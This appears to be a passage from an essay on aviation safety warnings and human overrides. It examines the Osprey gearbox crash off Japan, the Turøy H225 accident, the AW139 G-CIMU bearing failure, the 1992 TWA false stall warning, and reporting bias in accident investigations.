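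He had several reasons to do so. The crew found no other abnormal readings to confirm damage. Of those who discussed the messages, only the pilot and the tail scanner said they had seen a chip burn before. Earlier that day, a software glitch had restarted the mission computer three times and set off other fault messages, most of them side effects. None concerned the gearbox, but a day of minor faults could make one more message seem routine, much as false alarms did in the laboratory.

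The pilot also commanded the whole airborne part of the exercise. Sterz and colleagues say that a person overseeing a system needs fitting intentions. The pilot's were divided, because landing would have protected the aircraft but disrupted an exercise he had spent months planning. The crews had listed "pressure" among the four main risks on the flight's risk form.

The crew did not discuss the nearest airfield, which was about ten miles behind them at the third chip burn. The gearbox failed roughly 37 minutes later, so they would probably have had time to land there. Nobody can be sure, because the gearbox might have behaved differently under the loads of an earlier landing.

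The crew's navigation software may later have narrowed their choice of landing sites. The pilot used an app that could filter out airports with short runways, and the squadron planned with a 4,000-foot minimum. An Osprey can land vertically, so such a filter can hide usable landing sites. When the chips caution appeared, one nearby island offered a vertical landing and another had a runway, and both were closer than Yakushima.

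Near Yakushima, the airport's radio operator asked whether the crew had an emergency, and the pilot confirmed that they did. Nobody on board had used the word "emergency" until then. The pilot chose to wait while another aircraft took off. A message then appeared indicating that a chip detector had failed, and he said he was no longer worried because he assumed a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. The flight engineer reminded him that the chips caution was still showing.

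It would have been safer to treat the new message as the loss of a safeguard on a gearbox that might be breaking up, even though a bad detector was a possible explanation. If a monitor fails after issuing a warning, an automated system should likewise keep the warning active until someone has checked the part.

### Who was responsible for continuing

The accident board attributed the accident to the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions, which it said had prolonged the flight and ruled out an earlier landing elsewhere. It named inadequate risk management and poor teamwork as contributing factors.

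Critics have objected that this blames the crew unfairly, and the board's evidence gives them a good case for the period after the third chip burn. The manual left the decision to the pilot. The aircraft recorded gearbox vibration, but the crew couldn't see the data in flight because maintainers downloaded it afterwards. The board's list of seven human factors includes inadequate information, poorly designed or unsuitable equipment, and problems with instruments and warnings. The board also criticised how the Osprey programme as a whole managed risk.

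The case against the crew is stronger for the last 19 minutes. "As soon as possible" meant landing in the nearest safe area. Over water, the manual still let the pilot choose a place where survival and rescue were more likely, so flying to an airport was defensible. Waiting for traffic because the warnings might be false is much harder to defend.

The earlier cost rule shows why a pilot was the wrong person to set the policy. The aircraft cost $91.9 million. Assuming, for illustration, that abandoning the exercise would have cost $100,000, landing was worthwhile if it removed a risk of losing the aircraft greater than about 1 in 900, before counting any lives. A crew that rarely sees chip burns can't tell whether three of them mean a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but the programme office can estimate the risk from fleet records.

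Earlier safety assessments had reportedly assumed that crews would land promptly after such warnings, even though the manual let them continue. This mismatch can lead officials to accept a much larger risk than they realize. Suppose 100 gearboxes start to fail with a warning, and prompt landings would save 90 of the aircraft. If half the crews fly on until it is too late, only 45 aircraft survive. Losses rise from 10 to 55, more than five times the number an official would have assumed when accepting the risk.

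After the crash, the armed forces changed the rules to require landings after fewer chip warnings and removed crews' discretion to continue. This brings crews' behaviour closer to what the safety assessments assumed. It also means more landings for harmless specks of metal, but the services can estimate how many and crews can plan for them. The new rule gives the warning close to one-way authority. Because a crew over open sea can't land immediately, planners also have to keep a suitable landing place within reach.

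In November 2024 another CV-22B had a gearbox problem in New Mexico. The crew landed at once and nobody died. Comparing the two flights is a poor test of the new rules because the circumstances were very different. The 2024 crew were flying over land near their base, while the crew off Japan were mostly over water and running a large exercise. The second flight supports landing promptly when a safe place is close, but it doesn't show how many lives the rule would save over an ocean.

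### Turøy and the limits of silence

On 29 April 2016, an H225 Super Puma helicopter was carrying oil workers back from a North Sea platform when its main rotor came off near the Norwegian island of Turøy. All 13 people on board died. Norwegian investigators traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a gear in the main gearbox. Reportedly, neither the vibration monitor nor the chip detectors gave any warning.

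The crew received no warning because the crack grew mostly beneath the surface of the gear and shed little metal. No display, training or landing rule could have helped them, and a person with full authority to override the monitor would have had no reason to do so. The only other defences were a stronger gear, a different sensor or an inspection that could find such a crack.

The case matters for maintenance credit, under which the absence of an alert can replace an inspection. If the monitor can't detect a type of failure, the absence of an alert is no evidence that the gearbox is free of it, however many hours it has run.

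### A hole that a mechanic noticed

In June 2022, maintenance staff found a failure that their monitoring system had not flagged. An AW139 helicopter, G-CIMU, had returned to Norwich after landing on seven rigs in one day. During the daily inspection, staff noticed a hole in the cover over the end of the tail-rotor control. Behind it was a bearing so badly worn that it fell apart when they removed it. The AAIB's *Leonardo AW139, G-CIMU* (2026) concludes that the pilots would probably have lost control of the tail rotor if the helicopter had kept flying.

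The HUMS had 17 vibration sensors and could monitor 60 components, but this bearing was not one of them. The operator had reviewed the HUMS data and found nothing relevant. The manufacturer, Leonardo, re-examined the data after the failure and found a stable trend over the previous 200 flying hours. It concluded that the existing gearbox sensor could not reveal the fault. A green screen therefore showed the condition of the monitored parts accurately but gave no information about the failing bearing.

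The bearing was a known danger. In 2018, a nearly identical one seized on an AW169, a smaller relative of the AW139, and caused a crash outside Leicester's football stadium that killed all five people aboard. Leonardo then fitted a vibration sensor for the bearing to the AW169 and the AW189 and replaced its ceramic balls with steel ones. It made neither change to the AW139. The company said the sensor wouldn't fit, but the AAIB says the new kind of bearing could have been fitted.

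The recorded data still contained a sign of trouble. During the last day's flying, one of the pilots had remarked that the pedals seemed strange, with one further forward than the other. This led the AAIB to examine pedal positions, which the HUMS already stored but nobody routinely used to look for bearing wear. A worn bearing has slack in it, so the pilot needs a different pedal position to get the same thrust from the tail rotor.

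The investigators took nearly 900 flights, kept those with more than 100 seconds at 145 to 150 knots, and averaged the pedal position over that part of each flight. The average stayed roughly level until about 7 June, some 15 flying hours before the discovery, and then drifted steadily. The system's last alert, a spurious one about main rotor balance, came from data the operator uploaded on the same date.

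Fifteen hours would have been ample warning with a daily download. But the AAIB already knew which helicopter had the bad bearing and roughly what to look for. It compared the result with four healthy helicopters. Their averages stayed fairly level, but four is too few to estimate how often such a check would give a false alarm. The AAIB sensibly recommended that Leonardo explore the idea rather than adopt it at once.

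After the 2016 accident involving the S-92A G-WNSR, the manufacturer checked pedal positions at the helicopter's previous 11 lift-offs and found no trend before the failure. The two checks covered different phases of flight, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a sign that is useful on one aircraft may be absent on another, or need a different measurement.

The kind of anomaly detection tested in the CAA's trials might have found the drift in pedal position, but only if pedal position had been one of the model's inputs. A model trained only on the AW139's gearbox vibration would probably have missed the bearing fault, as the thresholds did, while even a simple average of the pedal position revealed it.

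### Explaining a failure without the evidence

A wrong diagnosis can persist even after a correct inspection. Mechanics had removed G-CIMU's bearing at 1,007 flying hours and refitted it, although the manual said to discard it. Leonardo and EASA judged that the removal had probably damaged the bearing, and their first emergency measures focused on refitted bearings and those with more than about 2,400 hours.

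At the AAIB's request, Leonardo then tested the explanation by pressing a bearing out of its housing under deliberately bad conditions, with a force about 50% above the bearing's quoted static limit. The bearing manufacturer found no damage. The breach of the manual was real, but it had not caused the failure. If the investigators had stopped at the breach, a maintenance program trained on their findings would have learned the wrong cause.

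G-CIMU's bearing was too badly damaged for investigators to tell how the failure began. Bearings removed earlier could show this, but operators generally threw rejected AW139 bearings away. The AAIB therefore recommended that Leonardo inspect a sample of removed bearings, including ones that still seem sound. Investigators had made a similar recommendation about critical parts after the Turøy accident.

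Regulators have done little about it. EASA proposed a general programme of such inspections in 2022 but withdrew it in February 2023 after comments from industry. It later rejected a recommendation to apply such a programme to parts already in service, saying existing rules were adequate. Anyone training or testing a diagnostic program on these parts therefore still lacks the inspection findings that would make good labels.

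Italy's air-safety investigation authority thought the AAIB had overstated the danger. In comments attached to the report, it said the AW139 fleet had flown about 4.69 million hours without an accident that might be related to this bearing. It added that operators were already asked to send in suspect bearings, and that Leonardo had found no deterioration in the few it received.

By the 3/n rule, that record supports a claim of less than one such accident in about 1.6 million hours. That is reassuring but not enough for a part whose failure could be catastrophic. The fleet had also had two complete bearing failures. In 2012 the aircraft was in forward flight and the crew landed safely, and in 2022 the aircraft was already on the ground. Either failure could have been catastrophic in a hover beside an oil rig.

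### When obeying is the mistake

A person can also cause an accident by obeying a false warning. In July 1992 a TWA Lockheed L-1011 had just taken off from New York's Kennedy airport when a faulty sensor set off a stall warning, which tells pilots that the wings are about to lose lift. The aircraft was able to climb, but the first officer handed control to the captain, who put it back on the runway. It landed hard, ran off the runway and burned out. All 292 people escaped.

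The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilots' response on poor coordination between them. It also blamed the design of the warning system, which could hide a defect, and TWA's failure to correct a recurring fault. Software that linked the scattered log entries might have led mechanics to the sensor before the flight.

Pilots must respond to a stall warning within seconds, whereas an engineer can read a maintenance alert in an office. But the accident shows why the timing of a false alarm can determine whether it is minor or disastrous. If the warning had sounded at the gate, it would have delayed the flight. This supports the AAIB's proposal to show helicopter crews vibration warnings before take-off and after landing, and is a reason for caution about showing them throughout the flight.

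### The overrides that leave no report

Accident reports are a biased sample of decisions about warnings. Investigators usually never hear about a pilot who ignores a false alarm and lands normally, and a mechanic who obeys a true alarm and replaces the part leaves only a line in a maintenance record. Reports are most likely when someone dismissed or missed a real warning and an accident followed, so anyone who reads only reports will think overrides nearly always end badly.

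Suppose crews receive 10,000 warnings and fly on after 1,000 of them. Ten of those 1,000 warnings concern a real fault, and five of the ten lead to an accident. The public sees reports on only those five flights, and in all five the crew was wrong to continue. It doesn't see the 990 cases in which the crew correctly judged the warning to be false, or the five in which the crew was wrong but had no accident.

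In this example, only 1 in 200 overrides leads to an accident, though the reports make an accident look certain. Even after correcting for that bias, the overrides may still be unwise. If an accident costs $50 million, each decision to fly on carries an expected loss of $250,000. If obeying the warning would prevent the accident, obeying is the better policy unless it costs more than $250,000 each time.

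Chance and classification also affect which cases become reports. The AAIB learned of the G-WNSR accident from the news media eight days later. The operator had told the CAA, but the company that ran the platform didn't know it also had to notify the AAIB. The AAIB investigated the AW139 bearing partly because it was already examining the Leicester crash. Italy's authority argued that the event was an ordinary incident rather than a serious one because nobody was flying when staff found the damage. If the AAIB had taken a narrower view of what to investigate, it might never have published one of the few detailed accounts of a person finding damage that a monitor could not detect.

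Investigators can correct some of this bias by looking at uneventful flights. After the G-WNSR accident, the manufacturer found that pilots had used full pedal travel in each of the earlier failures of that bearing. Full pedal would still be a poor warning sign if pilots often used it in gusty wind, so the manufacturer searched its archive of flight data and found that it was very rare. Full pedal became a plausible reason to stop a flight only after this comparison.

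An operator such as an airline could learn which people, alerts and reasons lead to good overrides if it followed up every overridden alert, whatever the outcome. Accident investigators can't learn this because they see only the cases in which something went wrong.
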